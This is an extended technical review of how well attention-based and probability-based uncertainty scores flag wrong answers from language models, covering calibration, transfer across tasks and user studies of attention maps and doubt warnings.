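To catch 90% of errors with this score, a product would have to flag well over half of its answers. No threshold makes both the presence and the absence of a flag reliable, so achieving both would require a better score.

Research benchmarks can make flags look more trustworthy than they would be in a product. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, between 57% and 96% of answers counted as errors, depending on the task and model. If 90% of answers were wrong, the example flag would be correct 96% of the time, but flags placed at random would be correct 90% of the time.

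### Calibration on marked answers

A product could show a percentage instead of a flag, provided the percentage is calibrated. Van Dijk sorts the answers into ten groups by predicted probability and reports the calibration error of the classifier trained on attention divergence. The table gives this error as the average gap between predicted and actual success, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
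|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 5 | 4 |

For Llama and Mistral, the classifier had its highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, but its percentages were also furthest off there. For Mistral, it was best calibrated on GSM8K, where its AUROC was only 0.79. A developer who chose a signal by AUROC alone could therefore display misleading percentages.

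Van Dijk attributes the poor result on TruthfulQA partly to the small sample. Each test used about 54 answers, or roughly five per group. If five answers each have an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by an average of 13 points by chance. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the 20 points. Overfitting is another possible cause, since the classifier for Mistral was trained on only about 218 answers and could choose from 1,024 attention measures. An overfitted classifier tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

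An average error of 6 points, as on TriviaQA, would be good enough for a rough display. But most answers fall in the groups where the classifier is fairly confident, so the percentages could be much less accurate for the doubtful answers, which are the ones users need to be warned about.

### Why calibration may not carry over

Calibration can fail on a new task even if the score separates wrong answers from right ones as well as before. Suppose a developer calibrates the example flag on questions where 30% of answers are wrong. The product would correctly display a 56% chance that a flagged answer is wrong. On easier questions, where 10% of answers are wrong, the true chance is 25%, but the product would still display 56%.

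This kind of error is simple to correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models for tasks such as spam filtering, describes shifting each prediction's log-odds to match the new error rate. Here the odds of an error before seeing the flag fall from 3/7 to 1/9, a factor of 27/7. Dividing the displayed odds of 9/7 by 27/7 gives odds of 1/3, which is the correct probability of 25%.

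The correction requires knowing the new error rate. The guide cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled examples were enough to recover most of the lost calibration. Fifty may be too few for a warning about rare errors. If 5 of 50 answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%, and the chance that a flagged answer is wrong would be between 9% and 46%.

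This kind of correction isn't possible when the relation between the score and errors changes. Van Dijk's classifier gives each head a fixed weight, but it selected different heads on different datasets. Context length can also distort its predictions. If a head always attends to the previous token, its entropy stays near 0, but its divergence rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, when the context grows tenfold. With a weight of 0.5 in the classifier, that head alone would raise the predicted chance of a right answer from 50% to 76%.

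Scores based on token probability have a similar problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns to convert token probability into expected agreement between repeated answers. The method was well calibrated on data like that used to fit it, but when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it did worse than raw token probability. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement changes across datasets.

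### Ranking on new tasks

Before considering percentages, a developer should check whether the score still ranks answers correctly. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Lookback Lens and TAD (the trained forerunner of RAUQ) lost most of their value outside their training tasks. The table shows PRR for five of the ten tasks, after training on either the same task or the other nine.

| Task | Lookback Lens, same task | Lookback Lens, other tasks | TAD, same task | TAD, other tasks | RAUQ |
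|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT19) | 0.613 | −0.018 | 0.592 | 0.087 | 0.509 |
| News summaries (CNN) | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.444 | −0.101 | 0.452 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.497 | 0.178 | 0.632 | 0.394 | 0.522 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.724 | 0.432 | 0.549 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.525 | 0.189 | 0.557 | 0.323 | 0.323 |

Lookback Lens beat RAUQ on seven of the ten tasks when it was trained on the task being tested, but lost on all ten when it was trained on the other nine. In the second case, it did no better than discarding answers at random for translation and news summaries, so training on nine varied tasks did not produce a general detector. Classifiers that read hidden states also did badly. The trained method whose performance dropped least, with an average PRR of 0.279, also used the probability of the whole answer.

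RAUQ's PRR is the same in both comparisons because RAUQ isn't trained. A RAUQ threshold still may not transfer between tasks, because PRR measures only the order of answers within one task. Typical uncertainty scores could be much higher for summaries than for trivia, and a threshold set on trivia might then flag nearly every summary. Vazhentsev and colleagues leave calibration in deployment to future work.

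Even an untrained score can fail on a new task. Agnimo and colleagues tested estimators on four tasks: answers based on supplied documents, short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where the model should decline to answer. They report AUROC and rank-calibration error, which works for scores that are not probabilities. A lower rank-calibration error means that quality falls more consistently as the score rises. Each cell shows AUROC followed by rank-calibration error, averaged over three models.

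| Score | Supplied documents | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.20 |
| RAUQ | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.16 | 0.44 / 0.35 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.19 | 0.67 / 0.18 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.25 |

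RAUQ ranked short answers fairly well, but its ranking was worse than chance on tasks involving supplied documents or nonexistent things. On those tasks, a RAUQ warning would tend to appear on the better answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RAUQ, because Agnimo and colleagues set α to 0.5 instead of the 0.9 intended for instruction-tuned models like these. Attention Score has a correlation of 0.61 with the number of tokens in the answer. On supplied documents, counting tokens works just as well as Attention Score.

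The ranking of the estimators depended more on the task than on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model and changed the task, the rankings barely agreed (Kendall's τ between 0.09 and 0.13). When they kept the task and changed the model, τ ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. A team that adds document summaries to a question-answering product should therefore repeat its tests even if the model stays the same.

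Such tests need marked answers, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that products in use rarely have them. One precaution is to set a threshold on each of two sets of answers, one resembling the expected questions and one deliberately different. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tried this with language models that make decisions and can abstain when unsure. The stricter of the two thresholds worked best at keeping errors among the accepted decisions within the promised limit. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment and say it needs confirmation. They also recommend reporting how often a system abstains, because one that always abstains never exceeds the error limit. For the same reason, a claim that a warning catches 95% of errors means little without the number of right answers it also flags.

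### Errors that show no doubt

Some wrong answers look just like right ones in the model's internal activity. If 30% of a model's errors are of this kind, a signal that detected all the others perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.85. Three types of error are especially likely to go unflagged.

A model may have learned a falsehood as fact, like the common misconceptions RAUQ missed on TruthfulQA. Repeated samples will then tend to agree on it too. A classifier trained on answers marked true or false may still catch some of these errors. Aiersilan trained one on the hidden states of a single middle layer, and it separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92, far above attention entropy. However, the classifier was trained on other answers from the same benchmark, so it may have learned to recognise typical misconceptions, which would be of little help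 with other kinds of falsehood.

The supplied document may be wrong, as in the earlier example of the misprinted opening year, and only a second source could expose the error. Tests of faithfulness count an answer that copies the misprint as correct. In the document task used by Agnimo and colleagues, human annotators marked only claims that the document contradicted or did not support. A threshold tuned on those labels would leave copied mistakes unflagged and would flag true statements that the document doesn't mention.

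Finally, the model may answer a different question than the user asked. Suppose the user asks when the museum moved to its present building, but the model interprets this as asking when the museum opened. "1931" is then a correct answer to the misread question, with clear support in the document, and both attention and output probability can be sharply peaked on it. A signal might show uncertainty between the two readings, but if the model is confident in the wrong one, there is no uncertainty to detect. Repeating the question in the answer ("The museum opened in 1931") would at least let the user spot the mistake.

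### Right answers that look doubtful

Flat attention also produces false alarms, most obviously when a right answer combines many passages. Suppose a user supplies twelve monthly reports and asks for the year's total attendance. A head that puts equal weight on all twelve figures at one step has an entropy of log 12, or 2.48 nats. If the model instead copied one month's figure as the total, the same head could have an entropy near 0. A threshold tuned on questions with one-line answers would flag the correct total and pass the wrong one. Models that write out their reasoning may avoid this by looking up one figure at a time, unless the score is computed from attention averaged over the whole answer.

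Comparisons, summaries and answers backed by several agreeing sources can cause the same problem, and people often give a model long documents for these tasks. Suppose that 200 of the 900 right answers in the first example combine several passages, and that the flag appears on 60% of those 200 answers instead of 20%. False alarms rise from 180 to 260, and the share of flags that mark wrong answers drops from 25% to 19%.

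Setting a separate threshold for questions that need several passages might not help much. In *SHIFT-JEV*'s experiments, sending different kinds of input to different thresholds added little. And if right answers to such questions have flatter attention than wrong ones, as in the attendance example, the score would rank those answers in the wrong order, which no threshold can correct.

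## Showing attention to users, and how people respond

To build a display or a warning from attention weights, a developer needs access to them, and the company that runs a closed model decides what outsiders get. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, obtained a probability for each token from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, mention an OpenAI web page with an option to highlight tokens of high or low probability. A developer can't work out attention weights from these probabilities, so one whose provider returns only text and token probabilities can't build an attention display. All the attention displays described below came from models that the researchers ran themselves.

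### Reading out the weights

Even with an open-weight model, reading the attention weights takes extra work. A head uses its weights only to add up the value vectors, so fast software can process the context in blocks, add each block's contribution to a running total, and never store the full set of weights. For a model with 1,024 heads and a 10,000-token context, storing all 51 billion attention weights would take about 102 GB at two bytes each.

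*RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) retrieves documents, has Llama-2-7B answer a question from them, and shows how much attention weight each document received. It generates the answer with vLLM, a fast program for running language models. Because vLLM doesn't output attention weights, RAGViz then passes the prompt and the finished answer through the model again, using a different library that does. On 50 short general-knowledge questions, generating the answer took a median of 1.46 seconds and the second pass took 1.19 seconds. The answers had at most 100 tokens, and the tool used short excerpts of the documents, so long documents could take much longer.

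A display doesn't need all the weights. For a 100-token answer in a 10,000-token context, the rows for the answer's tokens contain about a billion weights, or 2 GB. Averaging them over heads and layers during the second pass leaves a million numbers. But the individual weights can't be recovered from the average, so a developer who later wants to keep only the heads that track the answer has to run the model again.

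In models such as Kimi K3, most layers have no ordinary attention weights, so an attention map would leave out most of the model. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers use sliding windows, which can make averages over all layers misleading. Suppose every head that can reach a document gives it a weight of 0.40. A recent document then averages 0.40 over all layers, but one outside the windows averages only 0.10. The display would show the older document in a much paler colour, even though the heads that can reach both documents give them the same weight.

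### One answer in three displays

Suppose a user gives a model two texts about a museum. One is a guidebook entry that includes the museum's opening year, and the other is a longer newspaper article about its café. The model answers, "The museum opened in 1931." The table shows invented attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, for the step where the model writes "1931".

| Part of the context | Tokens | Total weight | Distribution |
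|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker (an attention sink) | 1 | 0.60 | One token |
| Guidebook entry | 15 | 0.15 | 0.09 on "1931", 0.04 on "opened", 0.02 over the rest |
| Newspaper article | 120 | 0.12 | Even |
| Question and answer so far | 13 | 0.13 | Even |

#### Shaded words

The most direct display shades each word of the context by its attention weight. BertViz, which Wang and colleagues describe as an open-source Python tool for visualising attention in transformers, suits researchers who can write code. In RAGViz, users drag the mouse across part of an answer on a web page. The page adds up the attention weights from the selected tokens and highlights the document words with the highest totals.

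If the user selects "1931", the year in the guidebook gets the darkest shade, "opened" is shaded less than half as strongly, and the article stays almost blank. If the user selects the whole sentence, the display adds the weights from every step, and "museum" could become as dark as the year without having influenced the date. The display also leaves out the 73% of the weight that fell outside the two documents.

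The colour scale matters too. If the darkest shade always marks the highest weight on the page, every answer appears to have a clear source, even when that weight is tiny. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.09 would hardly be visible. A truthful label for either version would be "Darker words received more attention weight while the model wrote '1931'."

#### Totals for each document

RAGViz also shows a cumulative score for each document. Here the guidebook has 0.15 and the article 0.12, which is 56% and 44% of the weight on the two documents. The article gets nearly half because it has more tokens. It doesn't mention the opening, and none of its tokens has a weight above 0.001. If it had another 120 tokens with the same scores, its share would rise to 62% and it would look like the main source.

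Dividing each total by the document's length would correct this, since the guidebook averages 0.010 per token and the article 0.001. However, it would make a long report look unimportant even when one sentence in it answers the question. A truthful label for the totals would be "Of the attention weight on your two documents, 56% was on the guidebook." The label "Source: guidebook (56%)" presents the guidebook as the source, which the number can't establish.

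#### A single confidence mark

A product could also use the entropy of the weights to show a single mark, such as a green or amber dot. In this example, the entropy is 44% of its maximum over all 149 tokens, but 72% over the two documents alone, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. If the product shows amber above 60%, the same answer would get a green dot under the first calculation and an amber dot under the second.

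The mark also doesn't show where the attention weight went, so the user has nothing to check. Its label has to come from tests on marked answers, for example "In our tests, 12% of answers with a green mark were wrong."

#### Removing a document

RAGViz also lets the user switch off a document and compare the new answer with the old one, which doesn't depend on attention. In one example, the tool used two documents to answer a question about the world's tallest mountain. It named Mount Everest but added that Mount McKinley might be taller, at 32,000 feet from base to summit, a figure that is far too high. When the user removed one of the documents, the new answer mentioned only Everest.

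Removing a document and regenerating the answer is an experiment on the model, so its result is easier to explain than a shade of colour representing attention. For example, an interface could truthfully display "Without this document, the answer no longer mentions Mount McKinley." However, the model must generate a new answer for each document tested, and the method can miss evidence that several documents share.

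Wang and colleagues suggest using attention to trace an error to its source. If an answer contains a false statement and attention was concentrated on one document, they suspect that document. If attention wasn't concentrated on any document, they suspect the model's own memory. Under this rule, concentrated attention doesn't mean that the answer is right. This is a more modest use of attention than predicting errors, because the user has already found the error. But they support the rule only with individual examples, and the measurements they report concern the tool's speed.

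### What people make of attention maps

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) tested attention maps directly with users, for a model that answers questions about images. Participants saw an image and a question, such as what kind of truck is in the picture, and earned a bonus for accurately predicting whether the model would answer correctly. One group saw only the image and question. Another also saw an attention map, made by averaging all the heads in the model's last layer. Two more groups saw improved attention maps together with an "error map", which highlighted regions that a separate module associated with mistakes.

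| What people saw | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Map from one chosen head, with error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Map trained to imitate human attention, with error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The percentages are the shares of correct predictions, from at least 2,250 ratings per group. The ordinary attention map made practically no difference.

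People were more likely to expect a right answer when the attention map highlighted relevant parts of the image. To measure relevance, Ray and colleagues compared each map with records of where humans had looked when they answered the same question. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. The model usually attended to the truck whether or not it named the right type of truck, so people were relying on a cue that contained almost no information about whether the answer was right.

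Choosing a single head widened the gap to 0.35 against 0.31, which again shows the drawback of averaging over heads. But the error maps probably account for much of the improvement in the last two rows. The module behind them predicted the model's success with about 70% accuracy, better than any group of people who saw its maps. A plain message from the module might have helped people more than the maps did. The paper describes the improvement as 30%, although the share of correct predictions rose by only about three percentage points.

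Alipour, Schulze and colleagues got more encouraging results in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020). Their 90 participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly in 10,513 trials. A control group saw no explanations, and five other groups saw attention maps, highlighted objects, written explanations or combinations of these. One of the five could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed. All five groups predicted more accurately than the control group, but the improvement was statistically clear only for questions the model got wrong.

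Those are the cases in which a warning matters most. But each group had only 15 people, and Alipour and colleagues used a test that normally treats every trial as independent, so a few unusually good or careless participants could have produced much of the difference. Unlike most chatbot users, who never find out which answers were wrong, participants saw the correct answer and the model's five most probable answers after each trial, so they could gradually learn what a bad map looked like.

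In both experiments, people made their predictions before seeing the model's answer. A chatbot user reads the answer first and can compare it with the highlighted passage, which should make an attention map more useful. Neither experiment tested whether flat attention helps people catch errors. Ray and colleagues used a relevance measure that depends only on the ranking of the regions, so a sharply peaked map and a nearly flat one could get the same score.

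#### Heat maps that contain no information

Research on image classifiers shows that a heat map can also do harm. These maps aren't made from attention, but they look much the same to a user. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 participants, some of whom saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of an image but contained no information about the classifier. They were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no map. A text display that averages in many irrelevant attention heads could have a similar effect.

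*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews user studies of explanations. In one, Biessmann and Refiano found that when explanations are easy to use, people may copy the system's errors along with its correct answers. In another, by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps helped people notice when a model relied on a misleading clue, but only under some conditions.

### Other ways of showing doubt

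Experiments with language models have mostly tested signals of uncertainty other than attention patterns, but they still show how people respond to an on-screen warning.

#### Doubt in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some groups, half of the answers began with doubt, expressed either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

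People gave the right answer 63.9% of the time when the AI expressed no doubt and 72.8% of the time when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. When it used impersonal wording for doubt, they were right 67.9% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from the result with no doubt. People who searched for themselves without AI did at least as well as any other group, answering correctly 74.2% of the time. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again.

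The improvement is remarkable because the researchers attached doubt at random to right and wrong answers alike, so as an error signal it had an AUROC of about 0.5. It helped because people had trusted a system that was wrong half the time, and any reason for caution was useful.

A random warning would be less helpful in a more accurate product. In the first-person group, expressions of doubt lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains whenever fewer than about 26% of the AI's answers were wrong, or about 43% with the impersonal wording. At an error rate of 10%, first-person doubt would reduce people's accuracy on the answers it accompanies by about 2 percentage points, and impersonal doubt by about 9. These are rough estimates from an exploratory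 analysis, but they show why a warning's success in an experiment doesn't prove that the signal behind it works.

#### Highlighted code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights on code that a language model had written. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens the model had given a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that other programmers had needed to change. The two kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

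Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit. People with these highlights took an average of 9.6 minutes, and their programs passed 30% of the tests. People without highlights took 9.3 minutes and passed 38%, while those with highlights based on other programmers' edits took 8.6 minutes and passed 50%. With so few participants, these differences in pass rate could be due to chance.

This is largely because the two methods highlighted different tokens. The model often gave low probability to correct words that start a new step, such as "class" or "return", or to names it could have chosen differently. In one program, the only thing that needed to change was an extra "0", which the highlights based on other people's edits marked and those based on probability didn't. People kept 74% of the tokens highlighted for low probability and 35% of those highlighted based on edits.

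The comparison favours the second method, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had already watched other people fix the same three programs. No product would have that advantage on new code, so the result is best read as showing how much a very good signal could help. An attention signal could easily share the weakness of token probability. In translation, for example, attention is often spread out at words like "the", which are rarely where the mistake is.

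#### Uncertainty at different levels of detail

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested three displays of uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini. The AI's answers were right for half the questions. One group saw no display of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth group saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red, which looks much like an attention map.

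The red shading made people agree with the AI more often, raising agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the effects of these two increases on accuracy almost cancelled out, and accuracy didn't change noticeably in any group. Some participants said the shading guided them to what needed checking, and others called it visual noise.

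The diagram instead led people to do less checking of their own, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but the AI produced them itself, and the researchers deliberately left overconfident scores in place.

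#### Hiding doubtful statements

A product can also act on a model's uncertainty without asking the user to interpret it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 employees of one company short AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the factual claims were false. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could consult the person's Wikipedia page.

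| Treatment of the text | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 3.22 |
| False statements highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| True statements highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| False statements removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False statements made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing false statements or making them vague clearly worked better than highlighting them. The low score for orange highlights is surprising, because human annotators had chosen what to highlight, and the difference from unchanged text could be due to chance. Perhaps some people took the orange for emphasis. (Do and Geyer call the blue highlighting the "attention" condition, but it has no connection with attention weights.)

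Hiding text is much riskier with an automatic signal. The flag described earlier catches 60% of errors but also marks 20% of correct items. If it were applied to individual statements and 10% of them were false, deleting every marked statement would remove three true statements for every false one. Users couldn't notice these mistakes because they would never see the deleted statements.

### What these results mean for attention displays

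The size of these effects can't be carried over to attention because the signals and error rates were different, but some of the behaviour probably carries over. People who see coloured words may agree with an answer more readily without getting better at spotting errors, and people who see a detailed explanation may stop looking elsewhere. An attention map has coloured words and looks like an explanation, so a developer should expect either effect until a test rules it out.

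The warning "I'm not sure" made people more careful, but putting it on every answer with flat attention would be misleading, because attention can also be flat when a model correctly combines twelve monthly figures. "Please check this answer" avoids this problem because it makes no claim about the model's confidence. It's an open question whether it works as well as the first-person wording, and the weaker result for impersonal doubt suggests that it may not.

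The best argument for showing attention is that it can lead the user to a passage for checking the answer. In the museum example, someone who sees the guidebook's sentence next to the answer can confirm the year in a few seconds. The sentence is useful even if the model's heads attended to it for an unrelated reason, because the user judges the sentence itself. A numerical confidence score doesn't direct the user to any such passage. None of the language-model studies above tested this benefit, since their displays marked the AI's own text or commented on it.

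But this argument supports showing a passage, and attention is only one way to find it. AT2's learned coefficients identify influential passages better than a plain average of the heads does, and a text search for "1931" would find the right sentence in this example. A product that uses attention to choose the passage could leave out the colours and percentages and offer a link labelled "Possibly relevant passage".

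The main argument against showing attention is that people take a relevant highlight as evidence that the answer is right. Ray and colleagues observed this with maps that looked equally relevant for right and wrong answers. The danger is greatest when a model attends to the right sentence but misstates it, or when the sentence itself is wrong. In the first case, a user who reads the passage will catch the error, but one who only notices that the highlighted sentence is on topic will trust the answer more. Displays should therefore make the passage easy to read, without a percentage next to it that would give people a reason to skip it.

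A useful experiment would show people answers alone, or with a passage chosen by attention, a passage found by text search, or a random passage from the same document. It would count the errors people catch and the right answers they reject. The random passage matters because any highlighted text might make people more careful or more trusting. A separate comparison could add a mark for flat attention to some answers and the same number of random marks to others.

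Such an experiment needs many people if the system's error rate is realistic. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, each group has to judge about 380 wrong answers. If each person sees eight answers, that takes about 96 people per group when half of the answers are wrong, and about 480 when one in ten is wrong. Both numbers should be higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. This helps explain why researchers include so many wrong answers in their experiments, even though people may treat a system that fails half the time differently from one that is usually right.
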